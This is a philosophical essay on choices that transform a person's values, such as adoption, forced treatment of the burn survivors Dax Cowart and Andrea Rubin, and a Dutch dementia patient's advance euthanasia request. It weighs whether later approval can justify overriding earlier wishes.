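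An observer may find it hard to tell the two men apart. If 95% of similar people favour staying child-free after thinking it over, each of them probably has a definite answer. If they split evenly, each might have a definite answer or none of them might, and the survey results would be the same either way. The rule also assumes that the government can avoid influencing the decision, but Joan's recruiting office has to either enclose the exemption form or leave it out, and either choice makes one outcome more likely.

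### Choices that create reasons

A man who has no answer still has to decide whether to adopt. Chang thinks he can sometimes create the reason he lacks. She distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. Suppose a child wants a new toy. The parent has a given reason to buy it, because the toy would make the child feel safe and happy, which is good whatever the parent decides. If the parent also commits to the child's needs, that commitment makes the child's wish a further, will-based reason for that parent.

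Will-based reasons can settle a choice only when the given reasons have run out. This happens when two options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good, as may be true of Joan's two lives. If parenthood and the child-free life are on a par for the man, he can commit to forming a bond with a child, and that commitment gives him most reason to adopt. He could instead drift into adopting because all his friends are doing it, or plump for it (pick it arbitrarily). Either might still lead to events that transform him, but he wouldn't have created a reason.

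Philosophers call such views voluntarist, and the usual objection is that they let people justify anything by deciding to do it. Chang recalls an example the philosopher G. A. Cohen used against Christine Korsgaard, in which a Mafioso would gain a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps off simply by choosing to. Chang replies that given reasons always take priority over reasons people create by committing to something. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice.

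This answers the Mafioso case, but it may not explain what authority a commitment has over the person who made it. If the man can create a reason by committing himself, he can presumably cancel it by changing his mind, even on the first difficult night. This worry is less serious for adoption than for choices that nobody else comes to depend on, because by then a child needs him, and that need is a given reason.

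Chang's view fits with Pettigrew's if the permissible weights allow either decision. Suppose the man may give his present self between 50% and 99% of the weight. He should adopt at 75% and stay child-free at 98%, so settling on a weight would settle the decision. Chang adds that people can make commitments without noticing. Her example is a man who thinks of himself as a bachelor but would die to protect the person he has lived with for decades. Someone who says he has never decided how much his future self matters may therefore be mistaken.

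If Chang is right, outsiders are in a weak position. A government might predict that a man will commit to parenthood, but until he commits, he doesn't have the reason his commitment would create, and the government can't commit for him.

Baumann (2018) is more pessimistic. He argues that the options in big decisions may not be comparable in the relevant sense, so there may be no rational choice and the idea of the person's own good may not apply. Unhappy Parent looks like a counterexample only if we assume that the earlier and later selves use the same scale, so that a life valued at 120 seems clearly better than one valued at 12.

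### Whether the selves use the same scale

Decision theorists usually measure utilities by asking which gambles a person would accept. They might give the worst life 0 and the best life 100. A third life then gets 40 if the person would be equally happy with it or with a 40% chance of the best life and a 60% chance of the worst. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, so theorists can stretch or shift each self's scale without changing that self's preferences, much as one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

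This doesn't matter when only one self counts, but it can reverse a weighted average. If we multiply both of the unhappy parent's numbers by ten, 8 and 12 become 80 and 120. He has the same preferences and would accept the same gambles, but life as a parent now scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 120 = 126, which is more than 120. Adding 100 to each of his original numbers instead gives a score of 124, also above 120. The selves' numbers must therefore share a unit and a zero before we can average them.

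Pettigrew can't avoid the problem by using only the order in which each self ranks the options. He compares a person choosing for their different selves to a state choosing for citizens with different values. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Pettigrew avoids this result by using numbers for how much each self values each option, but these numbers help only if they are comparable between selves.

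He replies that people can line up the scales by comparing differences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "matching intervals solution". The unhappy parent might judge that his valuation of parenthood has dropped by as much as the gap he used to see between a healthy life and a life in constant pain. If that gap was 116 points on his old scale, his new valuation is 128 − 116 = 12. A similar judgment about the child-free life might give 8. Two such points fix the zero and the unit of his new scale.

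This requires somebody who can compare how they value a life now with how they valued it before. The man can't do this before he adopts, so he would have to rely on parents who remember being child-free. Research on patients gives some idea of how far to trust such memories.

A colostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 current and former colostomy patients by post. Surgeons had reversed the colostomy in 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. The researchers also recruited 567 members of the public online. They measured how much each group valued life with a colostomy using a time trade-off, which asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest in good health. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current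 patients did, and about as little as the public did.

Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have misremembered life with a colostomy and relied on a theory of how it had affected them. If so, parents might also misremember how they valued being child-free. But the former patients might have remembered accurately and come to value normal bowel function more once they had it back. In that case, the two groups really do disagree about how good the same life is. The study also compared different people, not the same people before and after a reversal, and patients with reversible colostomies may have differed from the others from the start.

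Current patients don't think a colostomy is harmless either. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe asking colostomy patients to imagine having ten years left to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those 120 months to have normal bowel function. By this measure, life with a colostomy is worth 102/120, or 0.85, of life without one. But the scale may differ between people, because a month of life can matter more to one person than to another.

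Measuring moods allows comparisons between people who want different things, but a measure based on mood alone would treat kidney failure or paraplegia as almost no loss. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that people with these conditions often report moods close to those of healthy people, yet would still make large sacrifices to recover what they lost. They conclude that judgments of welfare need to draw on both moods and preferences, in a mix that depends on the case.

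Other studies suggest that patients and healthy people don't always use rating scales in the same way. *Decision-making strategies* reports earlier work by Boyd and colleagues that used a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). People with colostomies rated life with one at 0.92, while patients without colostomies guessed 0.80. Such gaps probably come partly from a failure of imagination, because they shrink when researchers ask healthy people to think about how they might adapt. But *It must be awful for them* found that how raters distinguish between milder and more severe conditions also depends on how their own health compares with those conditions.

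*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* uses an invented patient, Bill, to show how confusing it can be to compare one person's ratings over time. Six months after a prostate operation, Bill rates his health at five out of ten. He now thinks it was nine before the operation, but guesses that he told his doctor six at the time because he didn't yet know how bad symptoms could get. The doctor's notes show that he said three. Bill's health has therefore improved by two points according to the notes, but declined by four according to his memory. He may have changed what he means by a five, but he had also forgotten how anxious he used to be.

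Real patients show a milder version of this. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports three rounds of interviews with 44 people who had spinal cord injuries. At the first interview, they expected their health rating to rise 0.16 by the third, but it rose only 0.06. Their average rating fell 0.02 between the second and third interviews, but at the third they remembered a rise of 0.06. They may have raised the standard by which they judged their health, or simply misremembered.

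These findings cast doubt on precise comparisons between selves, but they don't rule out rough ones. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, adoption wins in Happy Parent if the future parent values his life at more than 24 on the present self's scale, and Pettigrew supposes that he values it at 128. In Unhappy Parent, staying child-free wins if the future parent values his life at less than 96, and Pettigrew supposes that he values it at 12. The scales could be badly misaligned without changing either verdict. Most real choices probably have smaller margins, so a modest error in the scale could change the verdict.

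### Whether future selves are like other people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul raises two objections in her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book. She doubts that people can compare their selves in the way Pettigrew needs, partly because of research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare. She also objects that he treats future selves as third parties. If the man were choosing for someone else, he could ask what would be fair to both of them. But he will be the parent himself, and a fair division of influence doesn't tell him how to regard values that will be his own but he can't yet share.

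The man's weights will probably change along with his values. Suppose that before adopting, he gives his present self 98% of the weight, so the child-free life scores 12 and parenthood 10.4. After adopting, he gives three quarters of the weight to the parent he has become, so parenthood scores 98 and the child-free life 12. His global utilities before and after adopting then conflict, just as his local utilities did. Pettigrew replies by comparing future selves to other people. Someone who chooses for a group must give the other members some weight, but needn't use the weights they would have chosen. This reply is much less convincing if future selves aren't like other members of a group.

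Pettigrew accepts that his view makes prudence partly a matter of morality. People often seem to criticize those who don't save for retirement as selfish or callous, as if they had wronged somebody else. That criticism is less natural for the man deciding about adoption. If he ignored the parent he might become, he would more likely seem short-sighted than unfair.

Chang describes a simpler approach that doesn't divide a person into several parties. The man can choose by his present preferences, after considering what he expects to want later. If he learns that he would probably be ecstatic as a parent, he may start to want to adopt, or he may only become less opposed to it. This avoids Paul's complaint about third parties, because he is making up his own mind. But how much the forecast affects him will depend on his present attitudes, such as his willingness to take risks. The parent he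 might become could reasonably object that those attitudes gave the forecast too little weight.

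## Two burn survivors and their different verdicts on being kept alive

Joan and the prospective parent in Pettigrew's example are fictional, so whoever tells the story decides what they approve of. Dax Cowart was a real man who begged his doctors to let him die. He survived, and spent decades telling audiences what he thought of the decision to keep him alive.

On 25 July 1973, Cowart, who was twenty-five and had flown for the Air Force, went with his father to look at some land in East Texas. Their car wouldn't start, and neither knew that a propane pipeline nearby was leaking. When the engine finally sparked, the gas exploded. Cowart ran for help until he met a farmer, whom he asked for a gun. His father died on the way to hospital. Gerrek (2018), in *Getting Past Dax*, reports that burns covered 65% of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and nearly all his fingers.

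His treatment lasted about fourteen months. The worst part was the tankings, in which staff lowered him into a bath of disinfectant. The New York Times' *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients' Rights, Dies at 71* (2019) quotes him as saying that even after heavy doses of morphine, the baths felt like alcohol on raw flesh. He repeatedly refused consent and fought the staff as best he could. According to Parsi and Winslade's *Why Dax's Case Still Matters*, a rehabilitation doctor in Houston accepted his refusal, but his mother and the family's lawyer then took him against his will to a burn unit in Galveston. Doctors there asked a psychiatrist, Robert White, to assess him, because a finding of incompetence would have let them override him. White concluded that Cowart was "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", and a second psychiatrist also found him competent. The treatment continued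 anyway, with his mother's consent.

### What Cowart approved of afterwards

In November 1996 Cowart shared a stage with Robert Burt, a legal scholar who had written about his case. By then Cowart was practising law, writing poetry and taking karate lessons. In the published transcript, *Confronting Death*, the two men agree on more than either seems to have expected. Cowart said that he was happier than most people and that he had been wrong to think a blind and disfigured life could not be worth living. But it had taken seven years for his life to become really worth living. During those years he could hardly sleep, and he tried to kill himself twice, or three times counting when he crawled over the rails of a hospital bed towards an eighth-storey window.

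Cowart also said that several times a year he asked himself whether, in the same circumstances and knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. His answer was always "a resounding yes". When an audience member asked whether he was glad the doctors had fought his request, he said no, and that he was grateful only that they had honestly believed they were acting in his interest.

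These statements are consistent because they answer different questions. Cowart had completely changed his mind about whether his life was good, but not about who should have decided.

It is harder to say whether the pain was worth it. Burt asked Cowart if he would tell a patient in the same position that the seven hard years now felt worth it, and Cowart said that would be the honest thing to do. Yet he had also said that he would not want to go through such pain again, and he gave the pain as his reason for not being glad. Perhaps he thought the years worth it now that they were over, but would not have agreed to them in advance. He also warned that the mind blocks out much of the pain, so that even he could no longer fully appreciate what a patient on a burn ward endures. If that is right, the later Cowart knew far more than the earlier one about living blind but less about the tankings,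 and neither was well placed to say whether the life made up for the tankings.

Cowart therefore endorsed the outcome but rejected the decision that imposed it. The nudge test that Pettigrew describes applies to the decision, so Cowart's treatment fails it, however much he enjoyed his life. Changing the weights in Pettigrew's average would not resolve his complaint, because he could rate his life highly and still object that others had chosen it for him. He said that freedom has to include the right to make wrong choices. Carter discounts some later consent because the treatment produced it, but the treatment did not produce Cowart's complaint, since he was already making it before the treatment had changed him.

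Cowart's case also differs from Joan's in that one of the options leaves no later self. Joan will have a later self whether or not she serves, but if the doctors had let Cowart die, nobody would have been left to be glad of it or regret it. A planner who counted only later approvals would always treat such a patient, since only treatment leaves anyone to approve. That would be a flaw in the method, and it gives no evidence that treatment is right.

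### What an observer could have predicted in 1973

The simplest prediction at Cowart's bedside would have been that his views would not change. That would have been right about his view of who should decide, but wrong about his view of his quality of life.

A better-informed observer might also have predicted Cowart's later quality of life correctly. Burt points out that Cowart entered hospital with the attitudes of a proud and very able-bodied young man. He told his mother he would end up selling pencils on a street corner, a fear Burt calls common among able-bodied people who have had little contact with disabled people. Similarly, people without colostomies expect life with one to be worse than patients report. So a doctor who had followed other badly injured patients could reasonably have told Cowart that he had a fair chance of a life he would value.

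Cowart did come to value his life, but a promise in 1973 that he would be enjoying it within three years would have proved false. The improvement also depended on events that no one at his bedside could have foreseen. In 1980 White, the psychiatrist the doctors had hoped would declare him incompetent, helped him to sleep, and Cowart dated the improvement in his life from then. His later work as an advocate for patients' rights grew out of the dispute over his treatment, so predicting it would have meant predicting that the doctors' refusal to stop treatment would give him a purpose.

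Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of Cowart's care, didn't think that asking to die showed "what he really wanted", The New York Times reports. He compared Cowart to a child who doesn't want an injection but holds out an arm for it. Baxter was claiming that Cowart had secretly wanted treatment all along, which is hard to reconcile with what Cowart did. He asked the staff to take him to a pay phone so that he could find a lawyer, and they told him that burn patients could not leave the ward. He dictated a letter to a nurse, apparently for his uncle, and later learned that it had ended up in the doctor's file. More than twenty years later, when he had every reason to be pleased with his life, he still denied that he had secretly wanted the treatment.

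It is less clear what Cowart would have wanted if the hospital had controlled his pain. He thought he would still have refused treatment at first, because of his injuries and the future he saw for himself, but that with pain relief and much better support "maybe I could have been persuaded". There is some evidence for this. He had refused an operation on his hands because an earlier one had hurt so much. A medical student came to talk with him every day, and eventually Cowart agreed to see the director of the burn ward, who promised as much pain medication as he could safely give. Cowart then consented, and the director kept his promise. But agreeing to an operation on his hands was a smaller decision than accepting decades of blindness. Whether a kinder hospital would have persuaded him to accept treatment may have depended on who happened to sit with him and on what day. If so, there may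 be no fact about what he would have decided.

### How long others may argue with a refusal

Burt agreed with Cowart that the final choice belongs to the patient, but he rejected the idea that a doctor who respects autonomy should simply ask patients what they want and do it. Burt thought that a doctor should ask why a patient refuses treatment, and should disagree if the patient says it is none of the doctor's business. In Burt's view, people shape one another's sense of who they are, so nobody forms such a wish alone. The doctor may also argue hard with the patient. Burt would have wanted to know how many blind people Cowart had met, and whether Cowart knew what someone with his injuries could still do.

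This takes time, and Burt thinks a doctor who says "give me time" has to spend that time with the patient and use it to find better pain relief. If the relief doesn't exist or doesn't work, the doctor should come back, admit failure, and accept that the patient has had enough.

Cowart accepted a good deal of this. If he were called to the bedside of someone like his younger self, he said, he would ask about the person's concerns, describe his own experience, including the bad parts, and be comfortable having a lively debate. The two disagreed about how long that debate could last. An hour on the burn ward had felt like an eternity to Cowart, and he would allow no more than a day for argument with a patient in pain like his. Less severe pain might justify a week or a month. If pain were not an issue, he would probably accept weeks or even months, but not years. He would have liked the right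 to decide for himself without delay, but was willing to give up some of that right so that people would make better decisions. He worried that doctors would treat any maximum as a minimum and hold on to patients who had already heard them out.

Even the longest of these periods is far shorter than seven years. In a few weeks of conversation, Cowart could have learned that he would probably walk again and that blind people practise law, but he could not have gained the outlook of a man who had done both. Anyone who wanted to wait for that outlook before accepting his refusal would have had to treat him by force for years. The conversations Burt proposes can correct a patient's mistakes about the facts, but they can offer only a forecast of values that the experience alone can produce, and the patient may believe the forecast and still refuse.

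A case from Hutchinson's podcast episode *I Would've Let You Die, Too* (2023) shows why the conversation can still be worth having. A man had written on notebooks, scrap paper and the backs of envelopes that he never wanted to be on a ventilator. When he fell ill, his daughter could not tell whether he knew that a ventilator may be needed for only a day or two. After he recovered without one, she asked what she should do next time, and he told her by all means to say yes. He may have been mistaken about ventilators all along, or coming close to death may have changed his mind. If she had asked him earlier, they might have known which.

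### Andrea Rubin

On 11 October 2014, Andrea Rubin, a 49-year-old health insurance sales representative in Ohio, got her car stuck at the edge of a parking lot. As she rocked it back and forth to free it, a spark set it on fire. The burns covered 58% of her body. Surgeons amputated her right arm below the elbow, and she lost most of her nose, her hair, and the sight in one eye. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months, so her 79-year-old father had to decide for her, and he told them to go ahead with treatment.

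Three close friends were certain that Rubin's father was wrong, and told the staff that she would not want to live without an arm or with a face she didn't recognise. One of them grabbed an ethics fellow, shook her, and begged her to get the treatment stopped. Monica Gerrek, an ethicist at the hospital, explains in the podcast that the friends could not overrule the father. If they had produced a text message or remembered the details of a conversation, she might have taken it to him and asked why he was consenting, but they had neither. Surgeons operated on Rubin nineteen times while she was sedated.

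Hospitals usually aim at substituted judgment in such cases. They first ask what the patient would have wanted, and they ask what would be best for the patient only if nobody can tell. Rubin says her friends were right about what she would have wanted. If someone had told her beforehand about the pain and the disfigurement, she would have said to let her go. Acting on an accurate prediction of her wishes, whether it came from friends or from a machine, would therefore have ended her life. She is now glad to be alive, and MetroHealth's *The Story of Andrea Hope Rubin* quotes her as calling herself "the best version of myself I have ever been". Gerrek reports her firm view that the burn team would have been mistaken to follow her friends' wishes, even though they matched what she would have wanted beforehand.

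On the podcast Rubin sounds less settled. She goes "back and forth" about whether her friends were right, and thinks that at the time they were. That could mean they correctly reported what she would have said, or that stopping treatment was right given what everyone knew then. Only the first reading fits easily with her view that the team did well to carry on, unless she is judging the team by how things turned out.

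Rubin endorses both the outcome and the decision to treat her, while Cowart endorses only the outcome, but they were judging different decisions. Nobody overrode Rubin, who could not speak when her father consented and never refused treatment once the sedation ended. Her pain was also very different from Cowart's. Her dressing changes were excruciating, but the nurses gave her medication, played her favourite music and sang along, and she came to think of them as family. Cowart called his own time in hospital pure hell. Parsi and Winslade point out that forty years of progress in medicine and bioethics separate the two cases. Cowart might have forgiven his doctors if he had been cared for by Rubin's nurses, and Rubin might not have forgiven hers if she had spent a year refusing the tankings.

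They do seem to disagree about competence. Rubin says she was unfit to make medical decisions for many weeks after the sedation ended, and she seriously doubts that patients with injuries like hers and Cowart's can make them early on. Cowart once conceded to an interviewer that a doctor probably can't ever be absolutely sure that a patient really wants to die. But he said the psychiatrist, White, visited almost a year into his hospital stay. Rubin's doubts may well apply to Cowart's first refusals and his request for a gun, but not to the refusals White heard.

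### The patients nobody can interview

Gerrek supports Rubin's view with a study by Brewster, Bennett and Gamelli (2006), who interviewed patients two to nine years after fires that burned an average of 61% of their bodies. All of them thought informed consent was unrealistic at the time of the injury and became possible gradually. None thought withdrawing treatment would have been right in their own case, and all were comfortable with the decisions others made for them in intensive care. Two said that the patient has the right to stop treatment, but that doctors should discourage it.

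The study had only six patients, all from the same medical centre, as Parsi and Winslade note. A more basic limit is that it included only people who were still alive. Researchers can't interview patients who died despite the treatment or killed themselves afterwards, and these are the people most likely to have thought the treatment a mistake. Suppose doctors treat a hundred patients who would rather die. Forty die anyway, in the burn unit or later by suicide, and 54 of the 60 survivors come to be glad they were treated. Interviews would show 90% approval, although only 54 of the original hundred ever approved. Cowart attempted suicide twice, and if he had died, interviews like these would have left him out.

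Some living survivors may not take part in studies. For *Qualitative Descriptive Research Investigating Burn Survivors' Perspectives on Quality of Care Aspects*, researchers invited 24 survivors and parents of burned children to two focus groups. Ten came, and only two of the patients had burns over more than a tenth of the body. People with injuries like Cowart's are rare, and some of them may not want to discuss their care.

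The best-known survivors are also an unusual group. Cowart became famous because his doctors ignored him and his protests were filmed. Rubin's story has reached the public largely through the hospital that saved her. According to Case Western Reserve University, she was the patient of honour at the hospital's 2018 gala, and its foundation gave her an award in 2022. Given how each became known, their accounts can't show how often survivors feel as either of them does, though there is no reason to doubt that both meant what they said.

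### Whether the earlier and later selves contradict each other

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it to suit limited options, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone might dismiss Cowart's or Rubin's contentment on this ground, because adaptive preferences seem to be poor evidence of what is good for a person. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the time from which one judges it. After a transformative experience, what people have adapted to wanting may be better for them, as they now are, than what they would otherwise have wanted. Judged from before the experience, a different transformation that did not involve adapting to less might still have been better for them. Terlazzo holds that both claims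 are true on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

This explains much about Cowart. Once he was a blind lawyer, a day in court was probably worth more to him than a day of flying would have been, given what he had come to care about. As a young pilot, he still had excellent reason to prefer a future in which he kept his sight. These judgments don't conflict, because each concerns what is good for Cowart as he was at a particular time.

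But the pilot's reason counts against the explosion, which had already happened when the doctors arrived. They could not give him back his flying career. They could only treat him or let him die, and Terlazzo's comparison between two ways of being transformed doesn't cover a choice in which one option is death. Cowart's earlier preferences are also a doubtful baseline. Parsi and Winslade remark that some of his early views about disability would strike people today as ableist, so if he adapted to blindness, he also gave up a prejudice about it.

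Some of the change in him was the correction of a mistake. In the 1974 interview with White, he said that he might feel differently if he could recover enough to walk and do other things normally. He did walk again, so his later happiness is partly consistent with what he said then.

Rubin's earlier and later selves differ more. The description she says would have made her refuse was accurate, but she changed her mind about how much her appearance mattered. The description covered the pain and the scars but left out the gratitude she would feel four years later. Nobody can know whether she would still have refused if she had heard about that gratitude, and her answer might have depended on how gently the doctor told her.

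The two judgments don't contradict each other once each is given a date. Treatment went against what Rubin would have wanted in 2014, and it was good for the woman she had become by 2018. Even a doctor who knew both facts on the night of the fire would have had to decide which to act on, and Terlazzo's argument doesn't establish which should take priority.

Rubin faces the same choice whenever she thinks about the future. Gerrek has been urging her to write an advance directive, and asked what she would want if an accident left her paralysed from the neck down. Rubin said she would not want to go on living, because that was her limit. Gerrek reminded her that she had once thought the same about injuries like the ones she now lives with. Rubin admitted that she didn't know, and couldn't say what her doctors should do.

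## A Dutch dementia patient's written request for euthanasia

A Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease, unlike Andrea Rubin, put her wishes about dying in writing, revised them once, and discussed them with her family doctor for years. Another doctor ended her life in 2016. Five official bodies later examined what she had written and disagreed about whether it had entitled the doctor to do so.

Public records do not name her, but Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call her Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. She had worked with young children all her life, and in over fifty years of marriage she and her husband had never spent a night apart. Her mother had lived with dementia in a nursing home for twelve years before she died, and three of her brothers had developed it too.

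Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 a doctor who meets six legal conditions is not punished. Above all, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If patients can no longer express their will, a doctor may act on a request they wrote while competent.

### Two versions of the request

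Mrs Cornel signed her first request in October 2012, soon after her diagnosis. In a handwritten clause, she asked for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband (translated in Buijsen 2022, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*). She absolutely did not want to go into an institution for elderly people with dementia.

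In January 2015 she signed a typed version, in which she still ruled out the institution but now wanted euthanasia "when I consider the time right". She trusted that she would receive it "at my request" once her quality of life had become poor enough. By the time a doctor considered acting on this clause, Mrs Cornel could no longer judge whether the time was right.

Mrs Cornel may have changed the clause for a practical reason. Wijsbek and Nys point out that the Royal Dutch Medical Association then required patients to confirm their wish before a doctor gave the drugs, and that a geriatrician had told her so. If that was her reason, she was following what she thought the rules required, not expressing a new wish to keep the decision for herself. But this explanation comes from a book by the doctor who later ended her life, and nobody seems to have asked Mrs Cornel why she made the change.

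### What she said about dying

While she was competent, Mrs Cornel told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. According to *In vertrouwen* (Pijnakker, 2022), when the doctor asked how things were at that moment, she always replied that she was doing fine. She never asked the doctor to go ahead. During 2015 she lost the capacity to decide. At home she began to say that she wanted to die, often adding a few minutes later, "But not now."

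The fullest dated record of what followed is *Beslissing in de zaak onder nummer C2018.352* (2019), a ruling by the Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg, the country's highest medical disciplinary board. On 28 January 2016 the patient no longer knew what euthanasia meant. When her family doctor explained it, she said it went too far. The doctor then explained that she might have to go into a nursing home, and she said, "OK, maybe then."

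She entered the closed ward of a nursing home on 3 March. Her husband told Marinou Arends, a specialist in elderly care there, about the written request. On 8 March Arends asked Mrs Cornel whether she wanted to go on living with dementia, and she said several times that she did. Two days later she said she would rather be dead if she became ill, "but not yet". On 29 March a visiting consultant asked her directly whether she wanted to die. She laughed it off and said it wasn't that bad yet.

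Yet about twenty times a day, always when she was under stress, the carers heard her say that she wanted to die. She mistook the other residents for her pupils, gave them tasks, and hit or bit the staff who intervened when the "children" disobeyed. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband until her hands hurt. On 9 April she suggested that someone hang her from a door, then noticed that the door was too low.

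Arends thought these remarks expressed passing emotion, because Mrs Cornel did not understand her illness. That is plausible, but the same reasoning applies equally to "I want to die" and "not yet". If neither remark expressed a considered wish, the twenty daily outbursts were evidence of suffering but could not confirm the written request.

### The euthanasia and the prosecution

Arends observed and filmed Mrs Cornel, and consulted the family, the family doctor, the nursing-home team and two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. They agreed that she was suffering unbearably. On 22 April 2016 Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, after discussing it with her husband and daughter. Mrs Cornel did not know she was about to die. The health inspectorate later complained that she had been making plans to eat out with her family that evening. Mrs Cornel sat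 up while Arends was injecting the drug that was to put her into a coma. Her family laid her back down, and Arends injected the rest.

The regional committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that Arends had broken the rules. It thought the written request was too ambiguous to act on, and that she should have stopped when Mrs Cornel reacted. In 2018 a disciplinary board reprimanded her. Arends had said that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had told her she didn't want to die, and the board replied that people with dementia keep the right to refuse. The highest disciplinary board reduced the reprimand to a warning in 2019.

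Prosecutors also charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. It was the first criminal prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 law. The District Court of The Hague cleared her in September 2019. *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020), a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, says the court found that Arends had ended a life on request, but that this was not punishable because she had met the legal conditions. That is slightly different from an acquittal, which is what people usually call the verdict.

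Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) report in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that the court thought Mrs Cornel's wish was clear when her request was read in context. She might have preferred to choose the moment herself, but her conversations with her doctors and family showed that she wanted euthanasia once she had to enter a nursing home. The court also thought it pointless to ask for confirmation from someone who could not understand the question.

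The case reached the highest court by an unusual route. As Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, explain, the appeal asked the judges to clarify the law and could not affect Arends herself. On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the District Court's decision and set out how the law applies to advanced dementia:

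- The written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing their will.
- A doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient intended, not only its wording.
- The doctor can't grant it if the patient's behaviour or remarks show that their condition is not the one the request describes.
- The patient must actually be suffering unbearably, and the doctor should consult two independent doctors.
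- The doctor may sedate the patient beforehand if they might behave unpredictably.

Under the ruling, once patients can no longer form a relevant will, they can't withdraw the request by what they say. Their remarks can still stop the euthanasia if they show that the patient isn't suffering unbearably or isn't in the state the request describes. Mrs Cornel's "It's not that bad yet" was therefore evidence about her suffering, and the doctors weighed it against her crying and her bruising search for her husband.

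Buijsen thinks the court didn't justify this reading of the law. On a literal reading, only someone in a deep coma is unable to express their will, and Mrs Cornel expressed hers every day. The judges relied on what ministers and members of parliament had said twenty years earlier, and never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may still be the best one.

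### How much the document had settled

Mrs Cornel clearly had a settled aversion to life in a nursing home, which she expressed in both versions of the request and in years of conversation. It is less clear that she had a settled preference for a doctor to choose the day of her death without her.

The District Court argued that if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, the document would have been no more than an announcement of a later request. But an announcement can be useful because, according to the Dutch government's letter, a written request can support or clarify a spoken one while the patient is still able to form a will. A woman whose memory was failing might well have wanted such support.

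The printed form she used is better evidence for the court's reading. By signing it, she accepted that a doctor might act on a request about which she "might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious", which suggests that she expected the document to be used after she lost capacity. But the Right to Die Society wrote that sentence, while Mrs Cornel chose the words about timing herself. She also had months when she could have asked for euthanasia and didn't.

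In principle, someone could have established some facts about Mrs Cornel's wishes. If they had shown her, in January 2015, the film that Arends later made of her, and asked whether a doctor should end her life if she came to live like that, she would probably have said yes. But her clause called for a different judgment, because in it she reserved the right to decide when the time had come. A person usually makes that kind of decision by living through the decline and finding that they have had enough. In 2015 she may have had no particular day or degree of confusion in mind.

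Asking what she would have decided in April 2016 if she had been lucid doesn't help much either. If she had been lucid enough to understand the question, she would have known where her husband was and why the other residents didn't obey her, so she would have been spared much of the suffering the question was about. In the document, she described what she dreaded but left the timing to be decided later, and she never made that decision.

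### Margo, who was happy

Wijsbek and Nys support the Supreme Court partly because Mrs Cornel's earlier values and her present suffering both seemed to favour euthanasia. Her case is easier in this respect than one philosophers have used to test their theories, in which the patient's earlier values and present condition favour different decisions.

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, regularly visited Margo, a woman with dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts that he found her severely impaired but also one of the happiest people he had known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose this Margo now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

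Dworkin would withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as having pleasant days and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life good or bad as a whole. People often give up comfort for a friendship or a project that matters to them. Margo's critical interests were those she had when she could still think about her life, and she had decided that she did not want it to end in dementia. Keeping her alive because she is cheerful would overrule her on the matter she had most right to decide.

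The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would give Margo the antibiotics. Dresser doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes, and points out that they may sign such documents with little idea of what dementia will be like. Margo now enjoys her days and doesn't remember the values that supposedly count against treating her, so it is hard to see what she gains if her doctors let her die. Dresser thinks doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who will bear the consequences.

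Dworkin's best reply is that people can have interests in things they will never experience. Someone who asks a friend to look after their children after their death cares about the children, not about the pleasure of knowing that they are safe. Margo's happiness also doesn't show that she has changed her mind. The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, contrasts her situation with the conversion of Saul, who became Paul. Paul had rejected Saul's values, whereas a person with dementia has merely lost sight of their own. Den Hartogh adds that, to him, the prospect of being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of dementia's horror and would not lessen it.

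This reply is a strong objection to the claim that Margo has adapted to dementia the way people adapt to using a wheelchair. But Dresser can answer that her argument doesn't depend on that claim. A baby hasn't reflected on its life and rejected anyone's values either, yet its contentment still gives us a reason to cure its pneumonia. Margo's contentment could matter in the same way even if it isn't a considered opinion.

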